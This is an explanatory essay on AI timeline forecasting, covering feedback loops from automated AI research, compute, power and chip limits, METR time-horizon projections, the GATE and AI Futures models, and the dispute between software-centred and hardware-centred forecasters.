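Over longer periods, hardware and the economy do respond, which can feed back into AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps to design chips, and better chips help software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

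Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, combine feedback loops by multiplying the elasticities along each loop and then adding the results. Suppose that 1% better software eventually leads to 0.5% better hardware, and that 1% better hardware leads to 0.6% better software. Each 1% gain in software then produces a further gain of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3% through the hardware loop. The table adds 0.6% from software research alone and 0.2% from the economy. All of these values are invented to show the method.

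| Loops included | Further gain from each 1% | Total gain, after all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Software and hardware | 0.9% | 10% |
| Software, hardware and economic output | 1.1% | No limit |

The three loops together sustain an acceleration, though none does so alone. Showing that software progress would fade on fixed hardware therefore does not rule out an acceleration that also involves hardware and money.

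The sum determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Suppose the software loop takes a month, the hardware loop two years and the economic loop five years. With the values above, the pace of software progress would rise by only about 7% a year. If the software loop returned 0.9% instead of 0.6%, the pace would rise by about 60% a year. The slow loops can raise the total above the threshold, but fast acceleration still requires a strong software loop.

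The economic loop is probably weak at first. By Jones's logic, a 1% increase in something that makes up 2% of the economy raises total output by about 0.02%, which pays for very little extra compute. AI companies' own revenue is a much more direct source of money and already pays for a large part of their computing. General economic growth becomes important to the loop only after AI does a sizeable share of all work.

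Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as very fast growth until some limit outside the model slows it. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

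The six-year simulation starts with all software research already automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from the past. This difference probably explains much of why their explosion takes until about 2060, even in their extreme case. The simulation shows that modest automation outside software can matter a great deal, but it gives little help in predicting when the six years would begin.

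### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Today a factory can't double its output just by buying more machines, because it also needs workers. If robots could do all the work, including making robots, the stock of machines could grow without human labor. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models of this case and conclude that fully automating production would have a dramatic effect even without automated research.

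A simple formula gives the growth rate:

yearly growth = output per dollar of machines × share reinvested − yearly wear

A rich economy's buildings and equipment are worth very roughly three years of its output, so each dollar of them produces about $0.33 of output a year. The table starts from that figure and then assumes much more productive machines, which make enough in a year to pay for their own replacement.

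| Yearly output per dollar | Share reinvested | Yearly wear | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 25% | 5% | 3% | 21 years |
| $0.33 | 100% | 5% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| $1 | 40% | 10% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| $1 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 13 months |

The top row resembles an ordinary economy. With machines as productive as today's, growth stays just below the 30% that Bayesian Investor expects, even if people reinvest everything. Growth of 30% therefore requires better machines as well as robots. The $0.33 is also generous, because people operate today's machines, and replacing them with robots would add to the cost.

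Longer construction times would also slow growth. In the calculation, each year's investment comes into use the following year. If new factories took two years longer to open, growth in the bottom row would fall from 90% to about 41% a year, and the doubling time would rise to two years. Shortages of minerals, energy or land would slow growth further.

The starting number of robots affects the date as much as the growth rate does. Going from a million general-purpose robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which is about 11 years at 13 months each and 28 years at 2.8 years each. Factories with human workers could build the first few million faster, since they don't depend on existing robots for labour. After that, reaching a billion would take most of a decade even in the most favourable row. Self-multiplying robots are therefore unlikely to relieve shortages of chips or power before 2030,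 but they could transform the supply of both in the 2030s or 2040s.

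## How forecasters turn limits into dates

Limits on power, chips, data and money restrict how fast compute can grow. To estimate how much these limits would delay a capability, a forecaster also has to decide how software progress responds to slower compute growth and how much effective compute the capability needs. The main forecasting methods differ a good deal on both points.

### The effect of slower compute growth

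Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 12× a year. If a shortage cuts growth in training compute to 2× a year while efficiency still grows 3×, effective compute grows 6× a year, and any given increase takes log 12 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.39 times as long.

But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so software progress may slow down too. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of compute has halved. If the growth rate of software efficiency also halves, efficiency improves 1.7× (√3) a year instead of 3×, and the same increase in effective compute takes twice as long.

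| | Compute | Software | Effective compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 years |
| Software unaffected | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years |
| Software slows in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 5.6 years |

Much of the dispute about limits is over where the delay factor falls between 1.39 and 2. Forecasters who think software progress comes mainly from ideas expect a factor near 1.39, while those who think it comes mainly from experiments expect one near 2. Forecasters who expect AI to take over much of the research could choose a factor below 1.39. To cancel the slowdown completely, software would have to improve 6× a year, about 1.6 times its earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

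### The tightest limit in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest training run possible by 2030 left out software. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of chip production, the researchers chose low, middle and high values (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a distribution to them. They combined these distributions to get a range for each limit.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
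|---|---|
| Power for one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power for linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |
| All limits together | about 2 × 10^29 |

Uncertainty lowers the combined estimate, because a run has to fit within every limit at once. If two independent limits each have an even chance of allowing a given run, the chance that both allow it is one in four. The effect is weaker if the limits tend to be high or low together. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, since a company that invests heavily in chips will also invest in power.

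Two of the other correlations look like they have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, so training runs should be longer when supply grows slowly. The published correlations are positive, which pairs long runs with fast growth. If the calculation used those signs, it made the ranges for power and chips too wide.

A limit on the size of training runs gives a date only when combined with a growth trend. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and would reach 2 × 10^29 after six more years of growth at 4× a year. Epoch AI therefore concluded that growth could continue at its usual rate until 2030. If runs grew 5× a year starting from Grok 4, they would reach the same size in early 2029.

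Epoch AI indicated what such a run might achieve only by saying that the model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It also based many inputs partly on what it called "our own guesses and intuitions", and it did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for a run of this size.

For its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extended existing trends and then looked for reasons each might break. If training compute keeps growing 4–5× a year, training runs will reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. This projection is half the 2024 one, a difference of about five months of growth. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty, though companies' spending plans already supported the trend until 2028.

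The update also extrapolated benchmark scores to estimate the minimum that AI would be able to do. Epoch AI declined to predict when general intelligence would arrive, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, and benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI. An extrapolation also does not show how much later a capability would arrive if compute growth slowed.

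### How METR measures time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate that delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's time horizons as the measure of capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

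The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.8. Raising the odds from 1 to 1 (a 50% success rate) to 4 to 1 (80%) then takes about 2.4 halvings, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several flaws in METR's horizon measurements. The people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled and therefore faster, which probably makes long horizons look too short. Because a single curve has to fit all the tasks, a model that improves on some of them can end up with a shorter horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to create and time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that the first two flaws make little difference in practice, but he worries that the cost will eventually stop METR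 from measuring the trend.

### Time horizons in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective training compute. The second describes how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more compute than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore:

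growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If compute growth slows, software growth slows in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so quickly. They also assume that laboratories keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion. The forecast then needs just one ratio from past data:

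future growth of horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

In this case, halving compute growth makes everything take twice as long. The equations don't include researchers, human or AI, so they rule out an acceleration driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast applies only while compute is the main constraint on research.

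They tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. A single straight line relating compute to horizon on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for differences in how models balanced data and parameters. The line's slope was 0.454, which means ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Most of these horizons were inferred from other benchmarks rather than measured, and the line seemed to flatten at the top.

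To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They measured the delays against a simple extrapolation of the time-horizon trend.

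| Length of task | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if returns to compute diminish | 50% | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028. Going from a week of work to a month takes about two doublings, or 14 months at the old rate of one every seven months. The forecast adds two years to that, so horizons would double only about every year and a half after the slowdown. This figure is rough because the published delays are in whole years.

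The last row shows how much the predicted delay depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening at the top of the line by fitting a curve in which each increase in compute adds less than the one before. This curve explained 97% of the variation instead of 95%, but it lengthened the delay for one-week tasks by five years. Data from two families of models can't show which shape is right for systems thousands of times larger.

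The forecast also assumes that past progress was steady, which is doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019–2025, but time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. Starting from the faster trend would bring all the dates forward, though slower growth in compute would still slow later progress.

### Adding researchers to the calculation

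Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out researchers, which seems a serious omission, so they also tested a version in which software progress depends on labour as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so a given increase would take 1.8 times as long rather than twice.

This is reassuring only if research labour keeps growing at the pace of human hiring. Suppose AI agents make it grow tenfold a year while compute growth falls from 4× to 2×. With the labour weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues used, horizons would grow about 12% faster than before the slowdown. But Ho and Whitfill, whom they cite for the weight, gave roughly two thirds to compute. With a labour weight of 0.33, horizons would grow 23% more slowly than before. The choice of weight hardly matters when labour grows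 1.6× a year, but at tenfold growth it determines whether slower compute growth delays progress at all.

Both results use a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than this function implies, agents would make up for less of the shortage.

### Models that simulate automated research

Other forecasters simulate the whole process year by year, including AI's growing contribution to research. The three such models with the most influence on AI timelines are Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), and the AI Futures Project's model.

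| | Growth of compute | Role of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | rises with spending and with AI's help in hardware research | an input to research alongside human and AI labour |
| *GATE* | depends on investment, with costs that rise as growth speeds up | no separate role, only total research spending |
| AI Futures Project | follows a projected path that slows over time | an input that limits what extra labour can add |

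Davidson built on a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra's median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson kept her approach to estimating the compute requirement but assumed that AI would speed up AI research. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute would be needed to go from automating 20% of them to all of them.

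With Davidson's own settings, the framework predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to AI Futures Project, updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the error therefore came from his growth rates, which were too conservative.

### GATE and the cost of growing quickly

*GATE* adds the rest of the economy. Investment buys chips and research, more effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Bottlenecks in chips, factories and other supplies all enter through one adjustment cost. If x is the compute added in a year relative to the existing stock, shortages multiply the cost of each new chip by:

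[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen here for illustration, a buyer who adds as much compute as already exists pays 2.3 times the normal price, and one who adds three times the existing stock pays 7 times. More money therefore always buys more compute, and growth ends only when heat from computing becomes a problem for the planet. Epoch AI puts that ceiling at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, a billion times the largest training run it considers feasible for 2030.

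Software research in the model depends on how much money is spent on it. The model has no separate limit on experiments, though a user can represent one by lowering the returns to research. If only the cost of chips rises, research spending can continue, so the model is closer to 1.39 than to 2 in the slowdown example.

Epoch AI converts effective compute into automation by setting the level of effective compute at which AI can do every task and a lower level at which automation begins to spread. Between the two levels, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Extra inference can replace some training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much inference has the same effect as making the training run ten times larger.

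Suppose that automation starts to spread at 10^30 FLOP and is complete at 10^36. Each tenfold increase then automates a sixth of the work that remained at 10^30 FLOP. At 12× growth a year, the transition takes 5.6 years. After the slowdown in the example above, it would take 7.7 years if software progress were unaffected and 11.1 years if it slowed in proportion.

With median settings, *GATE* predicts full automation in 2034, according to AI Futures Project. Epoch AI instead stresses that even with cautious settings, the world could within two decades build enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Both results assume that every task can be automated with enough compute. The amount required is also highly uncertain. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI says that attempts to derive it from the brain or from evolution give highly variable results.

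Investment is another weak point. A single imaginary planner chooses it for the whole world, and in the basic version this planner knows in advance how AI will develop. In such a model, AI investment quickly reaches more than 10% of world output. Actual AI investment in 2026 is close to $1 trillion, which is less than 1% of world output. Users can add uncertainty about AI's prospects, which lowers investment. The calculations can also fail, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

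### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project bases the compute requirement on benchmark trends instead of on the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading laboratory would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters chose the time horizon that such an AI would need and extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon. They adjusted the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's help with research.

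Compute is split in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, but the tasks it can't yet do limit the overall speedup. Once coding is nearly free, experiments become the main constraint. Further acceleration then depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing useful experiments and learning from them.

The group's previous model, from April 2025, gave a date of January 2027 for a similar milestone. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model gave December 2031. The table breaks down the five-year change.

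| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Weaker speed-up from AI before coding is automated | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experimental compute added as an input | about 1 year later |
| Other settings | about 1 year later |

Limits on inputs thus explain about two of the five years. The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters more. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo replaced this assumption with steady exponential growth, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

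AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

A simple extrapolation shows the relative size of these changes. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. At 4 months per doubling, it takes 50 months. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves another 6 months. The change in the estimated doubling time therefore shortens the forecast by about three times as much as the change in the requirement.

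### Coding speed and revenue as alternatives

Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

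Kokotajlo's median estimates are a 2× uplift today, a doubling time of 5 months and a 20× uplift for the Automated Coder, which together give 21 months. The table shows how the result changes with the first two inputs.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2× | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2× | 21 months | 15 months |
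| 4× | 13 months | 9 months |

Published estimates cover this whole range. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04–1.2×, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4×. The doubling time is even less certain. The forecasters based it partly on a rise from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users and the later one is an average from a different survey.

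Forecasters who use the revenue method assume that a leading laboratory's revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Because the method ties revenue to capability rather than to time, a slowdown in data-centre construction would delay the forecast date. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a laboratory uses to serve customers.

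All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but the agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the settings for all three. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### What the latest dates leave out

The newest dates from AI Futures Project are based on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, so they are earlier than the dates the same forecasters would give if they allowed for such delays. The group had been unclear about this before, and some of its members were already making the same assumption, so comparisons between its older and newer dates are slightly unreliable.

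The update also explicitly simulates the physical delay from training runs, since a better algorithm helps only after a laboratory has trained a model with it. This makes very fast acceleration after the Automated Coder less likely. The compute projections dated from December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had since become more optimistic about investment. None of the forecasts models data separately. Lifland thinks doing so would probably make his dates somewhat later.

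With Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowers these to 60% and 80% to allow for errors in the model and factors it omits.

Limits on compute have little effect on the earliest dates in these forecasts, because most of the projected slowdown comes later. OpenAI's 2025 projections had compute growth starting to slow in about 2028. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, progress has to continue with slower growth in both compute and staff, which AI Futures Project notes spreads the remaining probability over many more years. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a median arrival date of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

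## The dispute between software-centred and hardware-centred forecasters

The AI Futures Project's earliest dates fall before limits on compute would have much effect. Forecasters who expect hardware to determine the pace of progress doubt those dates because they think AI researchers would soon run short of chips, data or money. The two groups' estimates of when AI could do most office work differ by decades, even though both have the same public data.

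### The case for fast progress through software

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole group now expects it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

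The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, where the pace of progress appeared to have nearly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario their group published in 2025. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times. With the same 80% share, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, as Zvi notes, Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

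Eth and Davidson expect software progress to accelerate once AI can do all AI research, but they don't say when that will be. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because chip production or the electricity grid can't keep up. Anthropic considers this unlikely because progress hasn't yet slowed on any capability it measures. In the second, which it thinks the evidence favours, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of compute and on how fast they find more efficient methods. Anthropic thus expects AI to automate its research but still thinks hardware could set the pace.

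### The case for dependence on hardware, data and money

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimates that jobs people can do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and takes that as the revenue AI would earn if it did all of them. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

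He also gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade, while compute no more than doubled. If efficiency normally grows 3× a year, progress ten times as fast would mean growth of about 59,000× a year, not far from the 100,000-fold increase in Davidson's definition. The two probabilities overlap, and Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI's researchers about the overall conclusion. The dispute over dates is larger, partly because Erdil doubts that automating AI research will be much easier than automating remote work in general.

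Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who run Mechanize with Erdil, share his view that compute and data are complements. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already speeds up AI research but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to do so. He also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes or less. Benchmark trends would have suggested tasks of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

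The gap is real, but it reflects how independently agents can work rather than how much they speed up research. A researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still finish much sooner than without it. According to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR itself concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The two findings also come from different companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

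### Positions in between and changes of mind

Coding agents improved sharply in late 2025, as Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, was finishing research for a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he now finds the evidence for acceleration impressive but less decisive than it looks. For example, METR's time horizons compare AI with people who have never seen the code before. An employee who knew the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks, which would make the AI's horizon look much shorter.

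In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but worries that some people are overreacting. The table lists his estimate alongside others, including three from *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion between Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs: median 4 years |
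| Cotra | 2023 | the same: median 13 years |
| Erdil | 2023 | the same: median 40 years |
| Erdil | April 2025 | full automation of remote work: median about 20 years, 30% within 10 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: median 2027, previously about 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work: 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027: somewhat below 50% |

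Erdil's median fell by about half in less than two years, though the two questions differ slightly. A wider economic effect could take longer. His median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was about 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

Cotra does not give a new median in her post on METR's report, but she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The two camps disagree about whether the acceleration compounds.

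### Small experiments and large models

Davidson thinks researchers can learn enough from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. As an extreme case, Forethought describes unlimited AI researchers who replace experiments by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson doesn't consider this practical. AI researchers themselves run on chips, so they would use far more compute thinking through an experiment than running it.

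Erdil argues that most important innovations require compute for experiments to discover and help only in large models. Josephson found the same pattern, but he narrows the disagreement in his reply to Davidson, where he suspects that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are large enough to identify promising methods. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents could run 3,500 experiments at once on 200 chips each. If he is right, the largest laboratories have enough compute for many useful experiments, even if smaller ones do not.

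One of Anthropic's tests gives some support to both sides. The company had Claude agents work on how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Agents can evidently get a lot out of cheap experiments, but Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the failure Erdil and Josephson would predict.

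A laboratory could help resolve the dispute by reporting how many improvements found in small training runs still help at full size. If most do, Erdil would have reason to raise his 10% estimate, and if most do not, Davidson should lower his. A company could also train models of the same size for two years to see whether its efficiency gains shrink, as sceptics expect.

### How quickly returns to research fall

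Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts annual growth, in natural logarithms, at about 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software efficiency. With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on labour, combined input grew 1.15 a year, so returns to all research inputs were just under 1. If AI adds labour while compute stays fixed, only labour's third of the weight counts, and returns fall to about 0.3. That is far below the level at which software progress could sustain itself, and well below Eth and Davidson's estimates, which mostly credit past gains to researchers alone.

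Productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff provide a rough check on those weights. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If labour has a weight of one third, a sixfold gain in labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it 2.3 times as fast. METR's estimates imply about 1.7. These figures agree fairly well, although staff probably overestimate their gains and METR's figure covers a longer period.

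This would explain how very large gains in individual productivity can produce a modest increase in overall progress. The same calculation gives a further increase each time productivity doubles, so it doesn't imply a fixed maximum. If reported productivity doubles again over the next year and the pace hardly changes, Lifland and Kokotajlo would have good reason to expect a slower acceleration. If progress instead reached three or four times its old rate without faster growth in compute, Naam's estimate that the feedback is 5–10 times too weak would be hard to defend.

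### How long spending can grow

Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, at least initially. He estimates a brain's computing power at 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives about 10^25 FLOP/s for the world's population. Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 10^25 FLOP/s in 2033, over a decade before Erdil's median date.

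His later date therefore depends on growth slowing. If spending rose 1.8× a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach about $61 trillion in 2033, half of today's world output. Spending can't grow that fast for that long, so the argument for a slowdown is sound. The comparison with brains is much weaker, because nobody knows whether AI needs more or less computation than a person for the same work.

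So far, revenue growth has supported the forecast that spending will keep growing. Wiblin reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the six months to mid-2026. The rental price of an H100 rose 50% after December 2025, although the cost of computing power had fallen about 30% a year over the previous decade. He infers that AI's usefulness is growing faster than the supply of chips. High prices encourage investment, but they also reflect how scarce hardware has become.

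Erdil's case would weaken if revenue growth matched investment for several years. If revenue growth instead fell sharply while models kept improving, the software camp would have to show that research can continue at the same pace without ever larger budgets.

### Whether research skill carries over to other work

Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably to producing major results in about three years. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that AI research also has many easy gains left for tireless systems to find.

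In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the assumption that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI research is automated. He points out that AI companies have narrowed their efforts to coding and AI research. Naam also expects superhuman performance mainly where software can check the answer, as in formal mathematics. This plausibly describes progress so far, though skills learned on checkable work may improve other skills.

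Research judgement is harder to check, but Anthropic has some evidence on it. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in the wrong direction, and asked Claude for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's move. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. When the researcher's move had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but the main test was easier than ordinary research because it included only cases where people had done badly.

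Wiblin considers the gap between AI's performance on clean, checkable tasks and on messy work one of the biggest open questions in AI forecasting. He says AI still struggles to run a business, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and paperwork over long periods. If models became good at this without much training on it, sceptics should expect research skill to spread quickly. Years of progress in coding with little improvement in running a business would support Reed's view.

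### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts of both inputs and capabilities can now be checked against a few years of results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%.

| Forecast | Made in | What had happened by late 2026 |
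|---|---|---|
| Developers exhaust high-quality text between 2023 and 2027 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2022 | No visible halt; the 2024 revision, for all public text, gave 2028 |
| AGI in 2040 (Davidson's framework) | 2023 | Newer inputs give the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Leading-edge wafer output grows 5–20% a year (Epoch AI) | 2024 | About 50% from 2024 to 2025 |
| The largest training runs grow 4× a year (Epoch AI) | 2024 | Ahead of trend in mid-2025; no reliable figures for 2026 |
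| The leading site's power needs double every year (Pilz and colleagues) | 2025 | Roughly 2.3–2.6× a year since August 2024 |
| Growth in Nvidia's revenue slows (Erdil) | 2025 | Revenue doubled in the year to July 2026 |
| Numerical predictions of *AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | 2025 | About 75% of the predicted pace |

The power figure is an inference from two growth rates. The computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year, while energy efficiency has improved roughly 1.3–1.4× a year.

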